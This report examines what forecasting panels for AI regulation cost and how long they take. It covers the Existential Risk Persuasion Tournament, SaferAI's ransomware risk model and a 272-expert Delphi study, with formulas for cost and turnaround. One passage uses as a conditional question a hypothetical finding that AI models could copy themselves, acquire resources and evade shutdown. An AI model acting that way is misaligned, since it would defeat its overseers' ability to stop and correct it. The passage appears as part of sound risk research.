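# Cost, turnaround time and scalability of forecasting panels for AI regulation

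## What a forecasting panel does and what its cost consists of

Suppose a developer plans to release a new AI model and tells a regulator there is a 0.5% chance that, within a year, the model will contribute to an event that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The developer's own staff estimated this probability, and the developer has a commercial interest in a low figure. The regulator may therefore want a re-estimation, which is an independent estimate of a risk the developer has already estimated. One way to get one is to use a forecasting panel, a group of people or AI models who each give probabilities for the same questions. An organiser then combines their answers into a single estimate.

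Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 (whose harm thresholds appear in the example above) and the commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for assessments of large-scale risk but leave the details of the method mostly undefined. The paper draws on a workshop of 22 specialists, some of whom wanted developers to build the baseline model of a risk and outside evaluators to validate, challenge or extend it with their own information.

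The catastrophes in question have not happened, so an outside evaluator cannot look the answer up and has to rely on judgement, at least when the decision cannot wait for more research. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University recommends formally asking experts in that situation. His paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* describes the practice as neither low-cost nor low-effort.

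### Panelists and formats

Domain experts specialise in the subject of the question, such as AI, cybersecurity or biology. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought experts' estimates had the highest validity, but that few people know both the risk domain and current AI well enough to give them. Superforecasters are generalists who were among the most accurate in earlier scored forecasting contests. They are easier to find for a question that crosses fields, but it is unclear whether they can judge something as technical as how far a given AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack. In an LLM panel, the organiser replaces human forecasters with large language models (the systems behind chatbots), runs them several times, often with a different expert role in each prompt, and combines the outputs.

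The organiser can question panelists in several formats. Expert elicitation is the general name for a formal procedure for getting numerical judgments, and the uncertainty around them, from experts. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used it since the late 1970s, mainly to analyse air pollutants, and EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) treats it as a way to fill gaps where research is not feasible or data are not yet available. A Delphi study is an elicitation in rounds, in which experts give estimates, see anonymous feedback on the whole group's answers, and revise. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a two-round form of Delphi. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares it with four other protocols for use in healthcare decisions.

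In a forecasting tournament, many participants forecast the same questions and earn rewards for accuracy. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied this format to threats to humanity's survival. A standing panel is recruited once and then questioned repeatedly over months or years. Any of these groups can also give a conditional estimate, which is a figure prepared in advance for a stated level of AI capability. The regulator looks up that figure when a model reaches the stated level.

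### The work, step by step

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked volunteers to predict events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish on one reef. The subject is far from AI, but the paper gives dates and head counts for nearly every stage, so it shows where the labour goes.

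The work starts with writing the questions. A panel can't usefully answer "Will this model cause a catastrophe?" because each reader has to decide which harm, period and point of comparison it means. Hemming and colleagues had the agencies that collect the reef data review their fourteen questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous enough to scatter the answers. For AI, the number of questions is also a difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the organisation SaferAI, splits a risk into parameters for how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows. Experts then estimate most parameters at about five levels of AI capability, so a risk model with twenty such parameters would need about a hundred estimates.

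*Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) lists three roles in running a panel: an analyst who designs the elicitation and analyses the results, a facilitator who manages the experts and their discussion, and at least one domain expert who helps write the questions but does not answer them. One person can fill several of these roles, but the analyst and the facilitator should preferably be neutral about the decision. This is a reason for a regulator with a stake in the outcome to pay an outside organiser.

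Recruiting a panel takes many more invitations than the panel has members. Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people, of whom 101 consented, 76 completed the first round and 58 took part in the second, which is about five invitations for each panelist who finished. Most of those who withdrew after the first round had too many other commitments. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge had any important correlation with accuracy, so these credentials were little help in choosing whom to recruit. Hanea and colleagues report that current advice across the main protocols is to have four to ten experts, with a few extra to allow for dropouts.

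The organizers then brief the experts. The reef study used a teleconference and written instructions. Murray and colleagues, whose cybersecurity experts might never have estimated a probability before, add simple calibration exercises and advice on forecasting. Nearly all practitioners recommend such training, although Hanea and colleagues found no rigorous measurement of how much it improves judgments.

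In the first round, each panelist answers alone so that nobody defers to the loudest or most senior member. Under IDEA, panelists give four numbers per question: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. The staff then check the answers for slips, such as a number typed in the wrong box, put the intervals on a common scale, and send each group a chart of its members' anonymous estimates. In the reef study, panelists then held a ten-day discussion by email, and the facilitator collated and circulated their comments every day. In SaferAI's version, superforecasters join the discussion to probe the experts' reasons.

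Panelists then answer again, still privately. Of the 58 who stayed on the reef panel, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate. Hemming and colleagues had no control group that revised without feedback, so the gain may have come partly from reconsidering the questions.

Aggregating the answers takes little time once they are clean. The usual method is an average, sometimes with more weight for panelists who did well on test questions. Writing the report takes longer because a regulator has to be able to defend the figure. EPA's task force counts clear documentation and peer review among good practices, and a developer who disputes the result will want to see the panel's reasons.

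### Scoring a panel

Two measures of accuracy recur in the literature on forecasting. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *n* is the number of questions, *p* the forecast and *o* the outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

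Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated panel gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. For estimates given as ranges, Hemming and colleagues count how often the range contains the true value. Their groups' 80% ranges did so a median of 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. Good calibration alone proves little, because a forecaster can achieve it with ranges too wide to be useful.

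Neither measure will settle the dispute in the opening example. Suppose the panel answers 5%, the developer answers 0.5%, and the year passes without a catastrophe. The panel scores 0.0025 and the developer 0.000025. The developer does better, but by less than 0.003, and based on a single year with the outcome both had thought by far the most likely. To learn whether the panel deserves trust, the organiser has to add calibration questions, which resemble the real ones and have answers that are already on record or soon will be. Hanea and colleagues concede that these questions take time and add to the experts' burden, but think validation is nearly impossible without them. The answers can also take months to arrive. The reef panel closed in April 2016, and the last of its questions resolved in October.

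### Two formulas

The money can be set out in one line:

**Cost = fixed staff and platform cost + (number of panelists × hours each × hourly rate)**

A panel's person-hours are the total hours its members work, or the number of panelists times the hours each one works. In an invented example, staff and software cost $60,000, and ten panelists each work 20 hours at $100 an hour. The panelists work 200 person-hours and are paid $20,000, which brings the total cost to $80,000.

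The hours each expert spends depend heavily on the number of questions. Hanea and colleagues cite twenty questions a day as a reasonable load. At that pace, the hundred estimates in a twenty-parameter risk model would take five working days in the first round, and up to five more in the second if the experts reconsidered every estimate. This is consistent with Murray and colleagues, who needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert to complete one risk model.

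Turnaround time is the calendar time from the decision to ask a question to a usable estimate:

**Turnaround = set-up + (rounds × length of a round) + feedback between rounds + analysis and reporting**

Set-up covers question writing, recruitment and briefing. In the reef study, the first round lasted 14 days and the second lasted five, with 15 days of data checking, feedback and discussion between them. These 34 days are the "five weeks" that Hemming and colleagues give for their elicitation. The total excludes set-up and the analysis that followed the last answer. They had begun to advertise the study at a conference in January, so at least two months passed between the first call for participants and the last answer.

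The number of panelists does not appear in the second formula because panelists work in parallel. If the organiser in the invented example doubles the panel to twenty, the cost rises from $80,000 to $100,000, but everybody still answers within the same fortnight. Another round mainly adds time. Five more hours from each of the ten original panelists would add only $5,000 in fees, plus some staff time, but a third round on the reef study's schedule would add about three and a half weeks, including another period of feedback and discussion.

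A larger panel takes longer to set up, because twenty scarce specialists take longer to find than ten. The fixed cost also rises slightly with size, because a facilitator with eight groups has eight sets of comments to collate each evening.

An organiser who needs results quickly does better to shorten the rounds than to change the size of the panel. Hemming and colleagues suggest that, with enough funding, a two-day workshop or a teleconference could have replaced much of their five-week process. But every panelist would then have to be free on the same days. Murray and colleagues instead spread both rounds over a longer period, partly because it was hard to gather many experts at once and partly to avoid tiring them.

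### Fees, grants and full costs

A published sum for a panel may be a participant fee, a grant or the full cost. A participant fee is what the organiser offers each panelist, as an hourly rate, a flat payment or a share of a prize fund. It is part of the last term of the cost formula and may understate that term, because many experts are paid for their time by an employer or not paid at all. A grant is what a funder gives the organiser, and it may support several studies over some years or only part of one. The full cost includes the fees, the platform, the salaries and overheads of analysts and facilitators, the time that panelists donate, and the time that the regulator's staff spend commissioning and reading the work.

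In the invented example, the fee is $2,000 per person and the full cost is $80,000, not counting the regulator's own time. If a foundation had paid for the panel out of a $250,000 grant that also covered two other studies, someone could quote any of these three figures as the panel's cost.

Some of the disagreement about whether panels are expensive comes from what people count. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* presents remote elicitation as accessible on a modest budget. Hemming and colleagues call their own exercise cost-effective because, once the questions existed, it needed only a conference call, email, PDF forms and standard statistics. That list leaves out the facilitator's daily labour and the hours of 76 volunteers. Jackson and colleagues, who are concerned with AI risk and the small pool of people qualified to judge it, describe elicitation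 as often both costly and time-consuming.

Organisers rarely publish full audited costs, so a regulator that wants a total has to estimate it from advertised fees, reported hours and an allowance for staff. Hanea and colleagues write that, ideally, somebody would analyse the costs and benefits of each step of an elicitation.

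## What large AI risk tournaments have cost

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to estimate the chances of catastrophe from AI, disease, nuclear war and climate change. The recruitment notice, the institute's later posts and its funders' grant pages give enough figures to estimate the tournament's cost roughly. None of these sources is a set of accounts, so the totals below reflect what the organisers planned to ask for and to pay, which may differ a good deal from what they spent.

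About half of the participants were superforecasters and half were experts, but the institute's pages give different counts. Williams, in a post written jointly with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the introduction to a series of the institute's posts, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams is probably right, because the full tournament report lists 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate, a total of 80. The total cost hardly depends on which count is correct. But 33 of the 80 experts specialised in biology, nuclear weapons or climate, and a panel on AI risk alone could have left out most of them.

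### Four stages and 59 questions

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more.

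XPT had 59 questions, some of which needed several answers. For example, participants had to estimate the probability that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, with separate answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Regardless of the number of participants, XPT was a much larger exercise than the reef study, which had fourteen questions.

### Hours and fees

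In the recruitment notice, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They offered between $2,000 and $10,000 per person, depending on engagement and accuracy. For 169 participants, this implies:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per participant | 36 | 48 |
| Total person-hours | 6,084 | 8,112 |
| Fee per participant | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Total fees | $338,000 | $1,690,000 |

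Total fees were almost certainly well below the upper figure, since the organisers can't have rated all 169 people among the most engaged and accurate. At an average payment of $4,000, a number chosen only for illustration, fees would have come to $676,000. The notice also offered $2,000 prizes to ten people who filled in the application survey, which adds $20,000 for recruitment.

The number of hours participants worked is less certain. Clancy writes that they typically spent "dozens of hours", which is consistent with the hours given in the notice but also with twice as many. The tournament also lasted longer than planned. The notice gave a May start, but forecasting ran from June to 31 October, up to 22 weeks. Someone who kept to three hours a week throughout could have worked about 66 hours.

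Even 48 hours spread over 59 questions allows only 49 minutes per question for all four stages, including reading and replying to other people's arguments. One participant reported spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. At that pace the first stage alone would take nearly 90 hours, so participants who stayed within the advertised hours must have answered many questions quickly or skipped some.

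The total fees were high mostly because the panel was large. At the same fees, a panel of ten, the upper end of the usual range for expert elicitation, would cost between $20,000 and $100,000. XPT's organisers wanted more people because they were studying how two communities argue as well as collecting forecasts, but a regulator may not have that reason for a large panel.

According to Clancy, the organisers planned to award prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 after those dates. An organiser who offers such prizes still owes money years after the tournament, and somebody has to keep records and resolve questions until the last prize is due.

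For some questions, the XPT organisers also used a version of reciprocal scoring, which shortens the wait for feedback and payment. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes the method, in which members of one team of accurate forecasters predict the median forecast of another team. The organiser can score these predictions within days, even when the underlying question concerns 2100. The paper treats this as an imperfect substitute for scoring against real outcomes, and the method needs rules against collusion and low-effort guessing. A regulator also can't tell from the scores whether both teams are wrong.

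### Dropout and fading effort

In a public comment on the tournament report, a reader cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If those rates apply to the 89 superforecasters and 80 experts who started, about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished, a total of 111 people. By these figures, XPT's superforecasters dropped out at a rate similar to that of the reef volunteers, 24% of whom left between rounds. Its experts dropped out at roughly twice the volunteers' rate, despite the offer of payment.

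Dropout lowers the estimate of total hours. If the 58 people who left each did half the planned work, the total would fall to between 5,040 and 6,720 person-hours. Dropout may also lower the fees. If everyone who finished received $2,000 and the others received nothing, the fees would total $222,000, less than the low figure in the table.

The loss of experts is probably more serious than these savings suggest. Experts were already hard to recruit, and the institute had two analysts sort hundreds of applicants by publications and work history, with a third to settle disagreements. Of the experts it selected, 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about AI risk. If the experts who stayed were also those most interested in existential risk, the final forecasts came from a narrower group than the organisers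 had paid to assemble, and a developer who disliked the result would point this out.

Several participants wrote afterwards that their effort had declined. One recalled that by the third stage, when superforecasters and experts met, everyone had been working for months and the organisers no longer required forum posts. Another often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the details of the original question. The same participant found a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames too impersonal and would have preferred three to five people. These recollections come only from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how common the problem was, but they suggest that the most expensive stage, with both groups present, got some of the least attention.

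Morris, writing with the institute about plans for a second tournament, calls the first a "demanding multi-month marathon" and lists retaining busy professionals among its practical lessons. Higher pay might help with retention up to a point, but it would not speed up the slow replies. Spread over 48 hours, the lowest fee comes to $42 an hour and the highest to $208. The lower rate is unlikely to attract a senior AI researcher who can earn more elsewhere.

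### From planning to publication

Forecasting took less than a quarter of the 21 months between the first known planning grant and the first full report. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds much of this research, supported planning work by Tetlock in October 2021. The design paper by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock is dated 18 March 2022, and applications closed on 13 May. Participants forecast from June until 31 October. The institute released the report as a working paper in July 2023, about eight months after the last forecast.

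Formal review took longer still. The Unjournal published *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an independent assessment of the working paper, on 29 July 2024. The journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), followed in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Scoring also had to wait for questions to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall.

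The organisers could have calculated median forecasts within days of closing the tournament and given them to a regulator who had commissioned the work, without waiting for journal publication. Explaining the medians takes much longer. Morris reports that participants produced more than five million words of reasoning and discussion, or about 30,000 words each. An analyst reading 250 words a minute would need about 330 hours, or eight working weeks, to read it once. The institute turned this material into a 754-page report.

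Some of that labour was for research and would not be needed for re-estimation. A regulator would still need the panel's reasons, but shorter written answers would reduce both the cost of analysis and the time participants spend reading one another's answers.

Tournament results can be useful for years, which spreads the cost over several users. Clancy wrote a paper on whether faster scientific progress is desirable if it also makes engineered pandemics more likely. He treated XPT's forecasts as the best available and used them in his model. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were both well documented, but he had no agreed way to choose between them. He calculated that the experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did, and his conclusion about science could change depending on which group's forecasts he used.

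### Who paid for XPT

No single grant paid for the whole tournament. Its funders reportedly included the Musk Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on risks to humanity's long-term survival. The latter reportedly gave $200,000, which would not have covered even the minimum fee for every participant. *December 2021*, the fund's report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on its grants from late 2021, lists nothing for Tetlock or the tournament. It leaves out two grants at the applicants' request, and the money may also have come in another round, so the report neither confirms nor refutes the figure.

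The preparation had separate funding. Members of Founders Pledge, a network of entrepreneurs who give to charity, funded the design paper, and Open Philanthropy supported Tetlock's planning. An Open Philanthropy official said in the recruitment notice that his organisation had not funded the tournament itself. Calculating the total cost would therefore require adding up several funders' contributions without double-counting.

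After the working paper appeared, Open Philanthropy recommended a $75,000 prize for the institute in recognition of it. The prize rewarded work already done, so it is not part of the tournament's cost. Open Philanthropy also recommended a separate $60,000 grant to analyse forecasting accuracy in data from large competitions, which shows that analysis can cost a substantial amount even without a new panel.

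Another clue to staff costs is the grant of about $99,550 that Bergal and colleagues' fund gave Noemi Dreksler to survey experts and the public about AI for two years. Bergal hoped that a specialist in such surveys would become unusually efficient and make it cheap for others to get data when a decision depended on it. The grant, roughly $50,000 a year, is small compared with XPT's fees, but it funded one researcher, not a facilitated tournament with a software platform.

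### A smaller project on disagreement about AI

The institute later ran a project on AI alone. Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 grant to bring together superforecasters, AI experts and others who disagreed about how large the existential risk from AI is, and identify the arguments behind their disagreement. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that 22 people took part and spent "maybe 50 to 100 hours" each.

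This amounts to 1,100 to 2,200 person-hours, around a fifth to a quarter of the XPT estimate. But each participant spent more time than XPT's notice specified, all of it on one subject. The grant comes to about $6,800 per participant, or $68 to $136 per hour worked. These figures don't measure wages, because the grant may also have paid for staff and the institute may have added other money.

How many weeks such a project takes also depends on how many hours a week participants work. At XPT's minimum of three hours a week, 50 to 100 hours would take 17 to 33 weeks. The same people working full-time could finish in one to three weeks, if their employers released them.

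The extra hours did not produce agreement. Karger put the starting estimates at 25% for the group concerned about AI risk and 0.1% for the sceptics, and he saw very little convergence by the end. He thought participants had come to understand one another's arguments, but he saw no evidence that even 1,000 hours each would have brought them together. The institute had chosen these people because they disagreed, so an ordinary panel might converge more. But in the XPT, whose participants the institute had not chosen this way, Karger and colleagues found that neither superforecasters nor experts materially changed the other group's views during four months of discussion.

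When opinions are this far apart, the choice of panelists can matter more than the hours they work. Suppose every concerned member of an eleven-person panel answers 25% and every sceptic answers 0.1%. With six concerned members the median is 25%, and with five it is 0.1%. Replacing one person changes the panel's estimate by a factor of 250, and another round of discussion is unlikely to prevent that if members don't change their answers. A regulator could report the two groups separately at no extra cost, but it would then have no single figure to compare with the developer's.

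In return for the additional hours, the project got conditional estimates of how participants would change their long-run forecasts if particular events happened by 2030. One such event was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar independent body, that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. A regulator with that answer would know, before commissioning another panel, how far the sceptics expected to move. Over the whole set of questions the gain was small. Even the best short-term question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 25-point gap, after weighting each possible answer by its probability.

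### The Hypermind contract

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $121,124 contract with Hypermind, a forecasting company, to run a tournament on AI development with Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind*, which reproduces the funder's description, lists the tournament's four themes as hardware and supercomputing, benchmark performance, research trends, and economic and financial impact.

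These subjects suit questions that will have clear answers soon, such as the best model's score on a given test. Such questions are easier to write and score than questions about catastrophe, and their answers could inform a risk estimate but would not be one. The $121,000 price is also only partly comparable with those of the other projects, because it is what one of two collaborating organisations received. The description does not give the number of participants, their hours or how much of the money went on prizes. The figure is therefore not a safe estimate of what a complete AI tournament costs.

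Open Philanthropy notes in the description that it does not normally publish pages about contractor agreements and made an exception here, which helps explain why better comparisons are scarce. A regulator would most likely buy a panel through such an agreement, so the most relevant prices may be in unpublished contracts. The regulator would probably learn more by asking forecasting organisations for quotations than by searching further through grant databases.

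### Why the institute's large grants give no price per tournament

The institute's general funding grants are much larger. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $6,305,675 over three years, and Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* records a further $10,080,000 over three years, awarded in February 2025. These sums average about $2.1 million and $3.4 million a year.

The first two grants date from December 2022, after XPT's forecasts had closed. They may have supported some of the analysis and writing, but they can't have paid for running the tournament that summer. Their stated purposes were to develop a new modular forecasting platform and to test different forecasting techniques. The later funding is for research on methods, existential risk estimates and early warning signs. The institute also runs other studies, including a standing panel called the Longitudinal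 Expert AI Panel.

Calculating a price per tournament from these totals requires knowing how many projects they supported, how large each project was, and how much went to staff and software shared by several projects. A platform is expensive to build but cheap to reuse, so assigning the whole development cost to the first tournament would make it look far more expensive than later ones. As an illustration, dividing $6.3 million by three tournaments gives $2.1 million each and dividing it by ten gives $630,000 each, but neither divisor comes from the institute's records.

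## What structured expert elicitations have taken, in AI and in older regulated fields

To check one developer's estimate, a regulator would usually run a structured elicitation with about ten specialists on one risk. That ought to cost far less than a tournament with 169 people and 59 questions. The organiser loses some of that saving by splitting the risk into parts, because every expert then has to estimate every part, often at several levels of AI capability.

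SaferAI's December 2025 study of AI-assisted cybercrime is probably the nearest existing example of what a regulator would commission. The study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), presents nine risk models, each for one kind of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to state agencies that steal secrets. A panel of human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine, in which a moderately skilled group breaks into a small business and holds its data to ransom. For the other eight, the team used language models to simulate experts.

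### One ransomware model and nine experts

The ransomware model multiplies the four kinds of parameter in SaferAI's method, which this study calls factors, to get the expected harm per year:

**Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by 50%, the harm would rise to about $101 million. A panel has to estimate each factor separately, because it would miss most of this increase if it considered only the most obvious effect, such as better malware.

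The chance of success is itself a product of several probabilities, because the attackers must complete a series of steps, such as entering the network, moving around inside it and encrypting files. The team took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics. The model has ten factors in total.

The team described the AI's capability using five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two cybersecurity tests. Cybench has 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The experts estimated each factor assuming that attackers had unrestricted access to an AI system that could solve a given task but nothing harder.

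The experts first worked alone, giving the four numbers that the IDEA protocol requires for each estimate and writing down their reasons. Superforecasters then led an online workshop on the points of disagreement, and afterwards the experts answered again on their own.

### How the estimates multiply

The size of such an exercise follows from four numbers:

**Estimates = risk factors × capability levels × experts × rounds**

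With ten factors and five levels, each expert faced up to 50 estimates per round. Nine experts and two rounds make 900 estimates, or 3,600 separate numbers, and the first round alone could produce 450 written explanations. (An earlier SaferAI study that covered a single factor needed only five estimates per expert.)

A tenth expert would add 100 estimates but hardly any calendar time. An eleventh factor would add 90 estimates and a sixth capability level would add 180, and either would lengthen every expert's task. A third round would add 450 estimates and another period of feedback. An organiser who is short of time should therefore cut factors or levels before cutting experts.

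Murray and colleagues write that the process takes money and "weeks or months" of work from highly skilled people. Hanea and colleagues cite a load of twenty questions a day. At that rate, an expert would need two and a half days to make 50 estimates, and five days for both rounds if they reconsider everything. Nine experts would need 45 person-days, or 360 person-hours, excluding the workshop. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. At $300 an hour, the panel's time would cost $108,000.

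If all nine risk models were as large as this one, human panels for the whole set would take 3,240 person-hours and cost $972,000. That is about half to two-thirds of the hours that XPT probably took, and the panels would cover only cybercrime. These figures are illustrative and don't come from SaferAI's accounts. Using volunteers would reduce the fees but not the hours of work needed.

The calculation also leaves out the experts who helped before and after the panel met. Four cybersecurity specialists reviewed several drafts of the list of scenarios. For each of the nine models, another specialist checked the baseline, the level of risk without AI. The team had assembled these baselines from police and government reports, security companies' data and press coverage. A regulator would need to budget for this work as well as for the panel.

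### What the team left out to save effort

To reduce the number of estimates, the team did not ask about any factor whose baseline probability was already at least 85%, because such a step has little room to get easier. If attackers succeed at a step 85% of the time without AI, even perfect AI help there can raise their overall chance of success by only 18% (1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18). If they succeed at it 25% of the time, the same help could quadruple their overall chance. Each omitted factor saved 90 estimates across the panel and both rounds.

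The rule becomes riskier as an organiser skips more steps. With three skipped steps at 85% each, attackers get through all three only 61% of the time. AI that made all three certain would raise the overall chance of success by 63%, but a model that held these steps at their baselines would show no increase. The rule also does not work for the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage, because these quantities have no ceiling of 100%. The experts disagreed much more about these quantities than about probabilities, so the hardest questions still had to be asked.

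SaferAI also simplified how it handled the links between factors. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so the factors are unlikely to be independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that ten parameters form 45 pairs that might be related. Asking about every pair at all five capability levels would add 225 questions to each expert's 50. SaferAI's experts instead estimated each step's chance of success assuming the previous step had succeeded, which captures some of the dependence without extra questions.

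The team also considered drawing a detailed attack tree, a diagram of every route an attacker might take through a particular network. It decided against this partly because collecting all the necessary estimates might have been impossible.

Even after this trimming, the answers needed careful checking. One expert estimated a factor at only a third of its baseline value, which would mean that AI hinders the attackers. The expert may have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at all five capability levels. Someone has to look for such slips among hundreds of estimates and ask the experts about them, preferably before the second round.

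The regulator would also have to decide how much to rely on the result. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now, and present them as a starting point for criticism. A regulator may therefore learn from a first panel of this kind where experts disagree, but not get a figure it could defend in a dispute with a developer. A second panel should cost less, since it could reuse the scenario, the baseline and the questionnaire.

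### One in five experts says yes

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had an established record in the field or had taken part in similar studies, and nine (21%) accepted. A much larger project, described below, had almost the same rate, and so did the reef study, counting only the volunteers who finished.

| Panel | Invited | Took part | Finished every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Barrier Reef | 305 | 76 (25%) | 58 (19%) |
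| SaferAI ransomware model | 43 | 9 (21%) | 9 (21%) |
| 272-expert study, tracked invitations only | 826 | 163 (20%) | no separate count |

The three studies suggest that an organiser who wants ten experts should have about fifty names. They are too few to establish a general rate, and they differ in who was invited and how much work was involved. Finding that many names may be easy for cybersecurity in general. It is harder if the experts must also understand current AI, and harder still if the regulator excludes everyone who works for the developer, advises it or owns its shares.

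Recruiting a separate panel of nine experts for each of the nine risk models could quickly exhaust the pool. It would take 81 experts, and at SaferAI's acceptance rate the organiser would have to approach 387 people. The same experts could serve on several panels, but each would then have several weeks of estimates to make.

A low acceptance rate also affects how the result should be interpreted. The nine who agreed may have had more free time than the 34 who didn't, or more interest in AI risk, and the team calls them a convenience sample. A regulator could record why people declined and whether they differed from those who accepted. This would cost little and would help the regulator respond if a developer claimed the panel was biased.

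### A wider panel with broader questions

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk, from unequal performance across social groups to weapons and cyberattacks. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland collaborated on the study, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia supported it.

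For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual and once assuming it takes practical, affordable precautions. They also rated the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors, and the responsibility of each kind of actor. This makes 38 entries per risk, or 912 for someone who rated all 24 risks.

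Hardly anyone could have done that well, so the experts rated only the risks they had relevant knowledge of. On average, they claimed expertise in about eight risks each, according to the study's breakdown of expertise. Someone who answered every item on eight risks would have made around 300 entries, more than the 200 numbers SaferAI asked for in a round. But most of the entries were choices on a five-point scale, and explanations were optional in the first round. The number of answers is therefore a poor measure of the work unless one also knows how much thought each answer needs.

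Later rounds took less work, because the survey software filled in each expert's earlier answers and experts had to change only those that no longer seemed right. They saw charts of the group's ratings and other people's anonymous comments, with summaries that a language model had helped to write and a researcher had checked. Such summaries are a practical way to handle large volumes of text, like the more than five million words that XPT's participants left its organisers to read.

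Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. About half of XPT's experts reportedly dropped out, even though each was offered at least $2,000. The comparison isn't exact, but three surveys in three months are much easier to fit around a job than XPT's weekly work and online debate. Reducing the workload may therefore prevent more dropout among busy specialists than raising the fee.

Saeri and colleagues don't report the panelists' hours or payment in their description of the method. Authorship may have been a reward, since many of the paper's 188 authors took part as experts, and being an author of a widely read paper is valuable to a researcher. A regulator that runs a confidential panel on an unreleased model can't offer that, so it may have to pay more than the academic studies suggest.

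The total of 272 also overstates how many people judged any one risk. Only 84 claimed expertise in cyberattacks and weapons, and 34 in environmental harm. At least 163 came through tracked invitations and referrals, and most of the rest presumably came through a public form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. An open call fills a panel quickly, but a developer can easily object to the results on those grounds.

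MIT's results page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists national policymakers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes among the participants. Nine panelists worked for frontier AI companies. This breadth suits a study of priorities, but in a re-estimation some of the same people would have a conflict of interest because they were employees of the developer or colleagues of the officials who commissioned the panel.

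The broad questions limit what a regulator can do with the answers. The experts gave a 21.5% chance, on average, that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses) within five years if nothing changed. That figure covers AI systems in general, so a regulator can't use it to check a developer's claim that one new model carries a 0.5% risk over one year. Saeri and colleagues chose broad categories partly because finer ones would have demanded too much of the experts in a three-round study. SaferAI got finer detail on one kind of attack with one-thirtieth as many people.

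### Three to four months for a Delphi

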